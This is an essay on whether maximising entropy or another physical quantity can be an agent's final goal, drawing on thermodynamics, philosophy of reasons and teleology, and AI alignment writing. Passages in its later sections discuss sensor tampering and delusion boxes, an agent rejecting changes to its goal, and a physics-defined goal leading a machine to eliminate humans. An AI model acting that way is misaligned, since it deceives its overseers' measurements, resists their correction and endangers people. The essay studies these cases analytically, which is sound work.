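# Whether maximising a physical quantity such as entropy can be a goal for agents

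## Entropy, final goals and reasons for action

Entropy is a physical quantity that measures, roughly, how many arrangements of a thing's molecules would leave it looking the same from outside. In a system closed off from its surroundings, entropy tends to rise until it reaches a maximum. Some writers conclude that people and machines ought to increase entropy too, because nature does. Others argue the same for energy use or some related quantity. Effective accelerationism, a movement begun in 2022 that urges faster technological growth, similarly appeals to thermodynamics. Can maximising such a quantity be a goal for agents at all, and does anyone have a reason to adopt it?

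A woman might act only to raise the entropy of the universe. She burns her furniture in the garden in July, and runs hot water into a cold bath before draining it, and her only reason is that doing so increases entropy. A machine with the same aim would choose whichever available action added the most entropy. The physicist Max Tegmark touched on the machine version in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He listed entropy among the few quantities that can be defined rigorously for any arrangement of the particles in the universe, but in the same passage called it "hardly something we would want our AI to call 'utility'". The first remark concerns whether the goal makes sense, and the second whether it is a good one. Separating these questions requires some physics and some philosophy.

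### What entropy is

The definition that physicists owe to Ludwig Boltzmann is

S = k ln W.

Here W is the number of microstates that fit a system's large-scale description, such as its temperature, pressure and volume. A microstate gives the position and velocity of every molecule. The symbol ln is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. *On entropy, entropy-like quantities, and applications* (2022) explains that the logarithm is used for convenience. If two boxes of gas are side by side, every microstate of one can occur with every microstate of the other, so the numbers of microstates multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so two identical boxes have twice the entropy of one.

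An older definition, from Rudolf Clausius, who coined the word "entropy" in 1865, uses only heat and temperature, with no reference to molecules. When a body reversibly absorbs an amount of heat Q at temperature T, its entropy rises by Q/T, so the same heat raises the entropy of a cold body more than that of a hot one. The two definitions agree for a system in equilibrium, and Boltzmann's also applies to systems out of equilibrium, as noted in *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024).

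The second law of thermodynamics states that the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. It stays constant in an ideal, reversible process and rises in every real one. Clausius wrote, "The entropy of the universe tends to a maximum." *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2019) explains why, using Boltzmann's definition of entropy. All the arrangements that a system could have at a given energy can be sorted into groups that look alike from outside. One group, thermal equilibrium, usually takes up most of the room, say more than 99.99 per cent. As a system changes from one arrangement to another, it will almost always move into larger groups, which have higher entropy, and eventually into the largest. Strictly, the law therefore describes what is overwhelmingly likely, and small, temporary falls in entropy are possible.

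This involves some human choice, since somebody has to decide what counts as looking alike. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that the choice matters less as the number of particles grows. A bonfire has so many particles that the choice hardly matters.

### A worked case: 600 joules of heat

A large block at 600 K (327 °C) touches a large block at 300 K (27 °C), and 600 joules of heat pass from the hot one to the cold one. The blocks are so big that neither temperature changes noticeably.

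- The hot block loses 600 J ÷ 600 K = 1 J/K of entropy.
- The cold block gains 600 J ÷ 300 K = 2 J/K.
- Total entropy rises by 1 J/K.

An entropy increase of one joule per kelvin, divided by Boltzmann's constant, is about 7 × 10²². The number of arrangements open to the two blocks therefore grows by a factor of e raised to that power, a number with about 3 × 10²² digits. Heat flowing the other way would shrink the number of arrangements by the same factor, which is why nobody has ever seen a cold block warm a hot one unaided.

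The 1 J/K is a total, and it is the same whether the heat takes ten seconds or a thousand to cross. Entropy production is the rate at which a process creates new entropy, so it does depend on the time taken. It averages 0.1 J/K per second if the heat crosses in ten seconds and 0.001 J/K per second if it crosses in a thousand. "Maximise entropy" could refer to either the total or the rate, and an agent can wait only if its goal is to maximise the total.

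Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work, such as lifting a weight or driving a wheel. Energy is conserved, so all 600 joules still exist after the heat has crossed, but they have become less useful. An ideal engine between the blocks could have turned half of the heat into work, 300 joules, and passed the other 300 to the cold block. The hot block would have lost 1 J/K, the cold block would have gained 1 J/K, and total entropy would not have changed. When the heat crosses directly, those 300 joules of work are lost. OpenStax's *Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, a textbook chapter, gives the general rule that the work lost equals the entropy created times the lowest temperature available, which here is 1 J/K × 300 K. If there were also somewhere at 100 K to send waste heat, creating the same 1 J/K would lose only 100 joules of work. So creating entropy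 reduces free energy, but the size of the reduction depends on the surroundings.

Dissipation is the degrading of free energy into heat. This is what people ordinarily mean by "using" energy, since energy can't be used up in any other sense.

Now suppose the ideal engine does run and lifts a weight with its 300 joules. This produces no entropy. Then the rope snaps, the weight hits the floor, and 300 joules of heat spread into a room at 300 K. Entropy rises by 1 J/K, the same total as if the engine had never run. Someone who cared only about the final total would have no reason to prefer the wasteful route to the useful one, while someone who cared about how fast entropy rises would have skipped the engine.

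The second law implies that people raise total entropy whatever they do. OpenStax gives the example of a person who gathers iron ore, makes steel and builds a bridge. The builder lowers the entropy of that material but raises the entropy of the surroundings by more. Living things do the same with energy from the sun. Parts of the whole can grow more orderly until free energy runs out, a state physicists call heat death. The woman with the bonfire therefore cannot avoid raising entropy, and neither can her neighbour reading indoors, but the woman chooses her actions by how much they raise it.

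### The same word for uncertainty

In 1948 Claude Shannon, working on how to send messages over noisy lines, used a formula that is also called entropy. Shannon entropy measures the average uncertainty of a probability distribution. It is minus the sum of p log p over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

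A pack of cards shows the difference between Shannon entropy and thermodynamic entropy. A new pack in factory order has zero Shannon entropy for anyone who knows the order. After a thorough shuffle, about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders are equally likely, so the Shannon entropy is roughly 226 bits. But the cards are no warmer, and their molecules behave as they did before. In *Shuffled Cards, Messy Desks, and Disorderly Dorm Rooms*, a 1999 article for chemistry teachers, Frank Lambert put the change in the cards' own thermodynamic entropy at exactly zero. The dealer's muscles do raise thermodynamic entropy, because they burn food and give off heat.

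Even if Boltzmann's formula counts the possible orders of the pack as arrangements, the shuffle produces only about 2 × 10⁻²¹ J/K of entropy, which is k times the natural logarithm of 8 × 10⁶⁷. The 600 joules of heat in the earlier example produced over a hundred billion billion times as much.

Thermodynamic entropy is easily confused with uncertainty because Gibbs's entropy for physical systems has the same form as Shannon's. When all microstates are equally likely, it reduces to Boltzmann's. Some physicists, including E. T. Jaynes, have treated thermodynamic entropy as a measure of what an observer does not know. Goldstein and colleagues object with the example of an isolated room containing a battery heater that may or may not be on. Ten minutes later, the room's entropy is high if the heater was on (hot air, flat battery) and low if it was off. An observer who thinks the two equally likely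 and applies Gibbs's formula to those beliefs gets a value in between, which is wrong in either case. They also ask whether heat flowed from cold to hot before there were humans to be uncertain about it. I would not expect a defender of Jaynes to give up at once, but the objection is strong enough here to show that raising thermodynamic entropy and raising uncertainty are different goals that require different behaviour. An agent could raise uncertainty by shuffling cards or throwing away its notes.

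From here on, "entropy" means thermodynamic entropy unless another kind is named.

### Goals and reasons

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this distinction standard in discussions of artificial agents. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he imagined a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. It might also seek electricity and better eyesight, but only because they help it count. According to *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, an agent tailors everything else it does to its final goals.

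A rise in entropy can be a final goal, a means to something else or, most often, a side effect that is not a goal at all. A man who drives to work raises entropy, but he would be glad to raise less of it, since petrol costs money. A woman who mixes hot and cold water for a bath does intend the mixing, which raises entropy, but she would not bother if the tap ran at the right temperature. Only someone who would be satisfied to mix the water and then drain it without bathing has the rise in entropy as a final goal. To find out whether a person or a machine has that goal, one has to see what they do when they can have either the rise in entropy or its usual benefits, but not both.

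Philosophers also distinguish motivating reasons from normative reasons. A motivating reason is a reason for which someone acts. A normative reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way, whether or not it moves anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for a finance minister to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, in which case the normative reason still exists but does not motivate her.

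There may also be no good reason at all for an action. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a man named Galahad who sticks pins in the Paraguayan flag out of a murderous hatred of Paraguayans. His hatred and his beliefs explain why he does this, but nothing justifies it. Galahad has both an indefensible aim and a false belief that the pins will serve it. The woman with the bonfire has no such false belief, because fire does raise entropy. If anything is wrong in her case, it must be her aim.

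### Three questions

The topic now divides into three questions, which need separate answers.

1. Can an agent have entropy, or another physical quantity, as its final goal?
2. What would an agent with that goal do?
3. Does the quantity give any agent a normative reason to pursue it?

An engineer could show that an entropy-maximising agent is possible by building one, and physics could predict much of what it would do, but neither would establish whether anyone should adopt its goal.

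Suppose the woman with the bonfire is possible, and she suggests that her neighbour burn his chairs too. She tells him that if the fire puts 60 million joules of heat into air at 300 K, the entropy of the air will go up by 200,000 J/K. He agrees with the calculation, and he accepts that she sincerely wants this for its own sake. But nothing she has told him so far is a reason to burn the chairs. Bostrom is careful on the same point. His orthogonality thesis says that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction and planning, and he expressly leaves aside whether what a skilful agent does is morally justifiable.

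Whether she has a reason even to burn her own chairs depends on what normative reasons are, and philosophers disagree about that. On a simple desire-based view, a reason for someone to act is a fact that helps explain why the action would get them something they desire. Ronnie wants to dance, so the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go. Similarly, she wants to increase entropy, so the fact that burning her chairs would increase it is a reason for her to burn them. But this reason depends entirely on her desire. If she wanted to count sand instead, she would have just as good a reason to do that, and if she lost interest in entropy, she would no longer have this reason to burn chairs. Her neighbour, who was never interested in entropy, doesn't have this reason at all. On a value-based view, reasons come from ends that are good or valuable, so someone would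 have to show that more entropy is good. People who claim that nature determines what agents should aim at mean this to apply to people like the neighbour, so they need something stronger than the desire-based view can supply.

A 2016 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that normative reasons should be capable of moving the agents who have them, even if they often fail to. If no agent could act for the sake of entropy, it would be hard to see how entropy as such could be a reason for anyone, and the argument from nature would face a problem before any ethical question arose.

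## Physical tendencies, goals, and goals stated in physical terms

A red-hot piece of iron in a cool room always cools to room temperature, and total entropy rises as it does. The woman with the bonfire also increases entropy, and she wants more of it. Anyone who thinks that nature already has her goal must show that she and the iron are doing the same sort of thing. If they aren't, the second law gives no example of an agent with entropy as its final goal, and whether such an agent could exist remains open.

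### End points and goals

The biologist Ernst Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, distinguished processes that merely come to an end from behaviour that has a goal. He called cooling iron and falling stones teleomatic, meaning they reach an end state automatically, under natural laws and external conditions. The iron stops cooling when no temperature difference remains, and the stone stops when it hits the ground. He thought gravity and the second law of thermodynamics were among the laws that most often govern such processes.

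A turtle that swims ashore to lay her eggs is different. Mayr called behaviour like hers teleonomic because a program directs it. The program is coded information, already present in her genes and nervous system before she sets out, that leads her towards a particular end. Since the goal is in the program, no future event has to cause her behaviour.

Philosophers have used the Greek word *telos* for both an endpoint and a goal, and Mayr thought this had misled them. The end of a rainstorm, for example, is an endpoint but not a goal.

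The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels objected that a stone's fall is perfectly predictable, so one might as well say that the stone is programmed to fall. Mayr replied that when a falling stone kills somebody in the mountains, Engels would have to say that it was programmed to kill. This reply is weak, since Engels could say that the program covers only the falling. Mayr's account contains a better reply, which is that programs are specific and often unique, whereas all lumps of uranium decay under the same laws. A change to the turtle's program could send her to another beach without any change in the laws of physics, but a stone has only properties such as weight and shape, and no instructions that could be rewritten.

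Mayr was less settled about machines. He had once counted loaded dice as teleonomic, because somebody had fixed them to give a wanted result, but by 1992 he regarded human artefacts as mere analogues. Yet he also held that a program's origin doesn't affect whether it counts as a program. An extract from his 1988 book, in the mailing-list archive *Darwin-L Message Log 1:153* (1993), describes genetically coded behaviour as no more and no less purposive than that of a suitably programmed computer. By that standard, a computer that plans how to raise entropy would count as purposive, but a loaded die would not, because it contains no instructions.

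In *Changing ideologies*, a 1997 interview, Mayr treated planned behaviour as a further category and gave the example of lions that split up to surround their prey. He also said that cosmic teleology, an intrinsic drive in nature towards perfection, "simply doesn't exist". His evidence came from evolution. Some biologists had proposed that an inner drive pushes species along fixed lines, but closer study of fossils did not confirm the perfect trends they claimed, and no known genetic mechanism could have produced them. This evidence counts against a drive towards perfection but has less force against a claim about entropy, because nobody disputes that entropy rises.

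### From a gas to a planner

Mayr's distinction depends on what is inside a system, but other accounts depend on how it behaves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people may treat a thing as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps them predict it. He called this the intentional stance. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that moves predictably into a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances. Flint counts whatever does the optimising and whatever it acts on as one system, so his definition does not require a separate mind.

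MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Suppose a mouse sees cheese to its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. One could predict its behaviour by assuming that it picks directions at random. Alternatively, one could assume that it wants the cheese and is otherwise as random as its success rate allows. The score is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming that it wants the cheese, measured by the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually does:

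(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice. A mouse that always runs away from it scores the same, because that behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The maximum for ten two-way choices is 6.9. A mouse scores zero if its movements don't affect whether it gets the cheese.

A gas does badly on all these tests. If someone releases it in one half of a box, it spreads through the whole box, and physics predicts this without assuming that the gas wants to spread. In a simple model, each molecule is as likely to move left as right at every step, and more molecules leave the crowded half only because it contains more of them. Something that moves at random scores zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, whatever goal one proposes for it. The gas also does not fit Flint's definition,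 which requires a small set of target arrangements, because nearly all possible arrangements of the gas are spread out.

A rock that rolls into a valley is harder to exclude. It fits Flint's definition because it comes to rest at the bottom from almost anywhere on the slopes and rolls back if kicked part of the way up. *Defining optimization* classes simple cases of this kind as "boring optimization". If one treats the rock's direction as a choice between up and down, MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives it 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse, because one can predict its movement perfectly by assuming that "it wants to be low". Dennett's test does exclude the rock, since one can already predict where it will go from gravity.

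The rock scores well because the measure depends on which variables one chooses. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and note that any fully predictable system can get the top score with respect to its own actions. Without some restriction, one could call whatever a system did its goal, so the universe could have the goal of increasing entropy and equally the goal of producing a particular day's weather.

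A thermostat brings a room to 20 °C from a hot or a cold start, even if somebody opens a window. Flint's definition includes it, and it too can score 0.69 if the choice is whether to switch the heater on or off. Dennett was willing to attribute minimal beliefs and desires to thermostats. Saying that a thermostat wants the room at 20 °C is a useful summary for someone who doesn't know the wiring, but an electrician can explain what it does almost as well without saying so.

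The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a while, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, so on average it drifts towards the food. Mayr would call this teleonomic, because a genetic program controls it. The drift is unreliable, so the bacterium would score somewhere between zero and the maximum, like the 80 per cent mouse. Someone who knows no chemistry can still predict roughly where it will end up, which is what matters for Dennett's purposes.

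The intentional stance helps most with planners, such as people and chess programs. Hardly anyone could predict a strong chess program's moves by tracing its circuits, but a beginner can predict that it will win. It also plays different moves in different games to get the same result. In 1890 the psychologist William James drew a similar contrast between Romeo and iron filings. Filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in the way, whereas Romeo finds a way over a wall that separates him from Juliet. Like the filings, a rock caught behind the lip of a ledge stays where it is, because it would have to go up before it could go down. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that watching how a system responds to changed circumstances may separate true goals from those that merely fit its past behaviour.

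They also found that success at an easy goal is weak evidence of pursuing it. In a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where wind sometimes blew the agent towards a cliff, they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The best policy's score for reaching the target fell, because more ways of moving would have done well. Raising total entropy is even easier, because every real action does it. A rise in entropy is therefore no evidence that any agent is pursuing that rise, but consistently preferring the action that raises entropy most would be evidence.

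### Many starts and few ends

Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that pursuing a goal takes many possible starting states to few end states, so the entropy of the part of the world that the goal concerns falls. One of the examples is an attack in football, which can begin with the ball anywhere on the pitch and, if it succeeds, ends with the ball in a goal 24 feet wide.

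A gas goes from a state with few possible arrangements to one with many. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to divide 100 molecules between the two halves of a box, and only one of them puts every molecule in the left half. If the molecules start in that arrangement, they could soon afterwards be in almost any of the others.

The laws of physics are reversible, so information about a system's starting state can't vanish when the system reaches a goal. Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper who lets gas molecules pass from right to left but never back. One mole of gas ends up in the left half of its container from any starting arrangement, and its entropy falls by 5.8 J/K. But the demon's memory now holds a record of where the molecules were, about 6 × 10²³ bits. Wiping that memory at 300 K releases at least 1,700 joules of heat, which adds at least as much entropy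 to the surroundings as the gas lost.

Samengo also argues the converse, that an observer can ascribe a goal to any subsystem whose entropy falls. The gas with the demon would then have the goal of shrinking, and a freezing pond would presumably have the goal of becoming ice. Samengo accepts the case of the gas, and adds that observers ascribe goals only where it helps them to predict. Ascribing this goal to the gas would give wrong predictions whenever the demon stopped working. Even so, falling entropy is too broad a test, since anyone can use the weather forecast to predict that a pond will freeze, without ascribing a goal to it.

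The contrast between a gas's tendency and a goal also depends on counting arrangements of molecules. If the gas is described only by its pressure and temperature, many starting states lead to the same uniform end state, whether the gas starts bunched on the left or with a hot corner. Uniformity might then look like a target, but if a partition confines the gas to the left of the box, it stays there for good, like the filings behind the card.

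An agent can pursue entropy even if pursuing a goal means taking many states to few. Very few of the things that could happen to the woman's furniture this summer end with it burnt, and she brings about one of them whether or not the wood is damp or the matches are missing. Her target is narrow among the outcomes open to her, even though the smoke can be arranged in a vast number of ways.

### Salthe's view that the second law is a final cause

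The theoretical biologist Stanley Salthe rejects a sharp distinction between physical tendencies and purposes. He argues that the second law is a final cause in Aristotle's sense, the end for the sake of which something happens. He treats human purposes as a special kind of biological function, and biological functions as a special kind of physical tendency. On this view, a hunting animal serves its own ends and, more basically, the universe's movement towards equilibrium. Salthe emphasises that work is inefficient, since much of the energy that goes into any real task ends up as heat. This heat looks like waste to the person doing the task, but in his view it contributes to the movement towards equilibrium.

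A final cause should help to explain why one thing happened and not another. Building a bridge and blowing it up both raise total entropy, as every purposeful act does, so the second law can't explain why engineers built the bridge. Every purposeful act also conserves momentum, and nobody concludes from this that people act for the sake of momentum.

Matter also does not always undergo changes that would greatly increase entropy. Without a spark, a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen can sit in a flask at room temperature for years, although burning it would raise entropy a great deal. Something that aimed to increase entropy and could strike a match would do so. The woman did this to burn her chairs, which had stood in the same air for years without catching fire.

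Salthe could reply that a final cause need not be conscious, and that a barrier can block a tendency without abolishing it. A final cause would then be whatever direction things take unless something prevents them. The second law has a final cause of that kind, but so does gravity, and the term no longer refers to the kind of purpose the woman gives when she explains why she lit the fire. Salthe also relies on a stronger claim about physics, that systems take the fastest available route to equilibrium, which needs its own evidence.

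Physics does not determine an agent's goal, even in a theory of agents that starts from dissipation. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026), a speculative preprint, measures an agent's effect as the dissipation it causes in its surroundings, minus what would have happened if it had stayed passive. Dissipation from a star that would have exploded anyway is therefore not counted. To specify a goal, Fagan adds a separate mathematical operator that picks out the part of the effect relevant to the task. If an agent aimed at dissipation for its own sake, its operator would keep the whole effect, but the physics provides no reason to choose that operator over any other.

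### Whether an intelligent agent could have the goal

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which implies that an intelligent agent could have the goal of maximising entropy. The argument is that skill at predicting the results of actions doesn't depend on how one ranks those results. A chess program that searches for winning moves would search just as skilfully for losing ones if a programmer reversed the sign of its score. Likewise, a planner that can find the most profitable way to run a factory could look for the way that produces the most entropy.

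The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system can't represent a complicated goal, and an agent that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The goal of maximising entropy has neither problem, because the formula for entropy is short and intelligence would help an agent produce more of it. The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely anyone is to build such an agent.

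The main doubt is whether such an arbitrary goal would survive careful thought. If there are truths about what is worth pursuing, and nobody can understand them without being moved by them, then a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that burning chairs for the sake of entropy is pointless, and would stop. Bostrom answers that an agent could be intelligent in his narrow sense, good at predicting and planning, while missing moral truths or not caring about them. This protects the thesis but makes it weaker than it may sound, because a critic who thinks that real intelligence includes good judgement about ends can accept everything Bostrom claims and just use the word "intelligence" differently.

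Tegmark raises a similar doubt, based on experience. People often change their goals as they learn, and he knows of no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence. Evolution shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet people who understand this use contraception. An intelligent machine might likewise find its programmed goal banal.

The contraception example is weaker than it looks, because it shows how hard it is to instil an intended goal, which is a different problem from keeping one. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children, among other things. Few people ever had the spread of their genes as a final goal, so they didn't abandon that goal on reflection. Tegmark himself says that people feel loyal only to their emotional preferences, not to the genetic goal behind them. An agent whose final goal was to maximise entropy would judge a proposed change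 of goal by how much entropy would result, and would usually reject it. It would give up the goal for being arbitrary only if it already cared about arbitrariness. Humans do seem to care about that, and their goals are rarely so definite, which may be why the doubt persists.

### Tegmark's argument about well-defined goals

A goal also has to be well defined, and Tegmark thinks that physical quantities have an advantage here. A chess program can have a clear goal because its task is limited, but a machine that plans for the whole future of the universe has no such limit. He argues that, strictly, its goal would have to specify how all the particles should be arranged at the end of time, which may not exist in physics. An arrangement reached earlier would usually not last.

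Words such as "good" and "meaningful" don't solve the problem. Tegmark traces them to human evolution, and human preferences offer little guidance about most possible arrangements of particles, which contain no people, planets or stars. He imagines a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and churchgoing, but then learns enough about the brain to conclude that there are no souls, and its goal no longer refers to anything.

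Besides entropy, Tegmark lists several quantities that a machine could maximise and that physicists could probably define rigorously:

- the fraction of all matter that takes the form of one organism, such as humans or *E. coli*
- causal entropy, which stands in for a system's future opportunities
- the machine's ability to predict the future
- the universe's capacity for computation
- the amount of consciousness, if some physical quantity measures it

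He concludes that, of the goals anyone can currently program, only those stated purely in physical quantities are guaranteed to stay well defined as a machine becomes more intelligent. But he sees no reason to think any of these goals would guarantee humanity's survival. Humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a machine with such a goal could achieve it more fully by eliminating humans.

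That last step doesn't hold for everything on Tegmark's list. A machine that maximised the fraction of matter in human form would keep enormous numbers of humans, though with little food or space. A well-defined quantity can also be useless as a goal. Tegmark counts energy as well defined, but the energy of an isolated system never changes, so an agent there could do nothing to increase it.

### Entropy depends on the description

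A system's entropy can depend on the large-scale description used. Jaynes imagined two kinds of argon that differ in some way nobody has yet discovered. Suppose a partition in a box separates one mole of one kind from one mole of the other, at the same temperature and pressure. A chemist who knows of only one kind of argon removes the partition, notices no change, and calculates that entropy has stayed the same. A later chemist who can tell the kinds apart calculates that it has risen by 11.5 J/K. With membranes that let through only one kind at a time, she could have obtained up to about 3,500 joules of work from the mixing at 300 K. Each calculation is correct for the description it uses.

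Goldstein and colleagues say that the choice of description matters less as the number of particles grows. That applies to how finely a given set of quantities is measured, but not to adding a new quantity, such as the proportion of each kind of argon. With a thousand times as much gas, the two chemists would disagree about the entropy by a thousand times as much.

An agent that used the earlier chemist's description would have no reason to remove the partition, while one that used the later chemist's would remove it. "Maximise entropy" is therefore incomplete until somebody specifies which quantities count and how precisely. The goal is then definite, but it depends on a choice that physics does not determine. Under some choices, the agent could do nothing to raise entropy. Samengo points out that if a description specifies the exact state of every particle in the universe, total entropy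 is zero and always will be.

### When an agent's physics changes

An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc described how an agent can adopt a better model in which its old goal has no clear meaning. The agent then can't make plans until it has settled what the goal refers to.

The diamond-maximiser problem, posed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a simple case of a goal stated in physical terms. The task is to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, assuming computing power is no obstacle. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms. But if the agent starts with a model in which atoms are the smallest things and "carbon" is a basic label, that label will be missing from the new model it forms after discovering protons,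 neutrons and electrons. Either the agent or its builders must then decide that "carbon" meant atoms with six protons. This looks easy to anyone who has studied chemistry, but the builders may never have considered whether a diamond made of radioactive carbon-14 should count.

De Blanc proposed translating the goal by looking for a mapping between the two models in which matching states respond to the agent's actions in matching ways. He tried this on toy examples. But if two mappings fit equally well, the agent cannot use the old goal to choose between them.

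Goals stated in physical quantities can fail in the same way. Around 1800, many scientists believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and an engineer of the time might have considered "gather as much caloric as possible" a rigorous goal. Caloric does not exist, so a machine with that goal would have had the same problem as the one counting souls. Tegmark's word "guaranteed" is therefore too strong.

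Entropy has survived much better, since Clausius's quantity has recognisable successors in statistical and quantum physics. An agent with Clausius's definition would still have had to decide how to apply it to a gas in the middle of an explosion, which has no single temperature. After Einstein, it would have had to add up the entropy of the universe without a universal "now". Gravity is still a difficulty, because physicists have a formula for the entropy of a black hole but no agreed definition for gravitational fields in general. An agent told to maximise entropy would therefore have some trouble with new physics, though probably less than one told to maximise the meaningfulness of human life.

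### The instrument and the world

An agent learns about the world through its sensors, and it may end up maximising their readings. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined highly intelligent agents with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own sensory input. They argued that agents would use the box if they sought reward signals, goals defined by their observations, or accurate predictions. An agent that sought knowledge would have little use for it, because input it had written itself would teach it nothing.

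No everyday instrument measures entropy directly, so an engineer might have a machine measure the heat from a fire and the air temperature, then divide the heat by the temperature. If 300 joules go into air at 300 K, the result is 1 J/K. But if the machine packs its thermometer in liquid nitrogen at 77 K, the result for the same fire is 3.9 J/K. A machine whose goal was a high reading would do this, although the fire produces no more entropy than before.

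As a remedy, Bill Hibbard proposed defining the goal in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its sensor readings. Such an agent would predict the actual amount of entropy and see that chilling the thermometer achieves almost nothing. But its model must then contain something that represents entropy, which brings back the problem of what happens when the model changes.

It may not be possible to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it wants entropy or a high reading. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence a target only through an intermediate thing, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate thing as towards the target. So if a machine can raise its reading only by raising entropy, it will score at least as high for wanting entropy as for wanting a high reading, even if it cares only about the reading. To find out which it wants,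 somebody would have to give it a way to raise the reading without raising entropy, such as the liquid nitrogen.

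## Agents built to maximise the entropy of their own futures

Researchers have built simulated agents whose only objective is to maximise an entropy. These agents look ahead at what they could go on to do and move to wherever the possibilities are most varied. The quantity they maximise has the form of Shannon entropy and is calculated over a probability distribution of their own possible futures, so they do not try to raise the thermodynamic entropy of their surroundings.

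### Counting paths on a small grid

An agent lives on a three-by-three grid. At each step it must move one square up, down, left or right, and it cannot pass through the outer wall. The top left corner is a pit, and an agent that enters it stays there for ever.

Suppose the agent counts the paths open to it. With one step left, it has four paths from the centre, three from the middle of any side, two from an ordinary corner and one from the pit. With two steps left, the count for a square is the sum of its neighbours' one-step counts, so the centre has 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 paths. Repeating the addition gives the counts for longer paths.

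| Starting square | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 4 | 12 | 30 | 86 |
| Middle of a side, away from the pit | 3 | 8 | 24 | 61 |
| Middle of a side, next to the pit | 3 | 7 | 19 | 46 |
| Pit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all the paths from a square are equally likely, their entropy is the natural logarithm of their number. With three steps to go, that is ln 30 = 3.4 at the centre and ln 1 = 0 in the pit. The agent can make its paths equally likely by choosing each move with a probability proportional to the number of paths that follow it. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) also assumes that every available future path is equally probable, and derives from this the choice an agent is likely to make now.

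Next to the pit, with three steps to go, the agent has 19 paths. Twelve begin with a move to the centre, six with a move to the ordinary corner and one with a fall into the pit, so it falls in one time in 19. An agent that looked only one step ahead would fall in one time in three, and one that looked four steps ahead would fall in one time in 46. Even without an instruction to stay alive, these agents avoid the pit, more or less reliably, because few paths lead through it.

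### The causal entropic force

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, modelled a preference of this kind as a force. Physicists already described ordinary entropic forces with the formula F = T∇S, where T is the temperature and ∇S, the gradient of the entropy, gives the direction in which entropy rises fastest and how steeply it rises. For example, a stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules have many more crumpled arrangements than straight ones.

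Wissner-Gross and Freer kept the formula and replaced the arrangements with paths:

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at X = X₀.

- X₀ is the system's present state.
- τ is the time horizon, which fixes how far ahead the paths run.
- S_c is the causal entropy, equal to −k times the sum of p ln p over all the paths that start from a given state and last for time τ. Here p is the probability of each path and k is Boltzmann's constant.
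- T_c is the "causal path temperature", a number that sets how strong the force is.

Suppose T_c is 300 K, and moving one micrometre to the right would double the number of equally likely paths open to a particle. S_c then rises by k ln 2, about 10⁻²³ J/K, over that distance, so the force is roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ newtons to the right. S_c has the units of thermodynamic entropy because its formula includes Boltzmann's constant, but it measures the variety of possible paths.

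The force vanishes if the time horizon is zero, if nothing is random, or if all places are alike. To get any effect, Wissner-Gross and Freer had to put their simulated systems in bounded spaces and add random kicks from a heat bath.

A simulated particle in a box moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. In another simulation, a cart ran along a track with a pole hinged to it. The pole hung down at first. The force acted only on the cart, but the cart swung the pole upright and kept it balanced. Wissner-Gross and Freer's informal explanation is that an upright pole can reach any other angle with little extra energy. Letting the pole spin would also have produced many angles, but less variety in its speed and direction of rotation.

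The other two simulations imitated tests that psychologists give to animals. In the tool-use puzzle, a large disc stood for the animal, and a small disc sat inside a tube too narrow for the large one to enter. The large disc knocked a second small disc into the tube, freeing the one inside. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments each had a handle attached to the same string. The two discs lined up and pushed down on both handles together, which pulled a third disc within reach. The force acted on each of the two discs independently.

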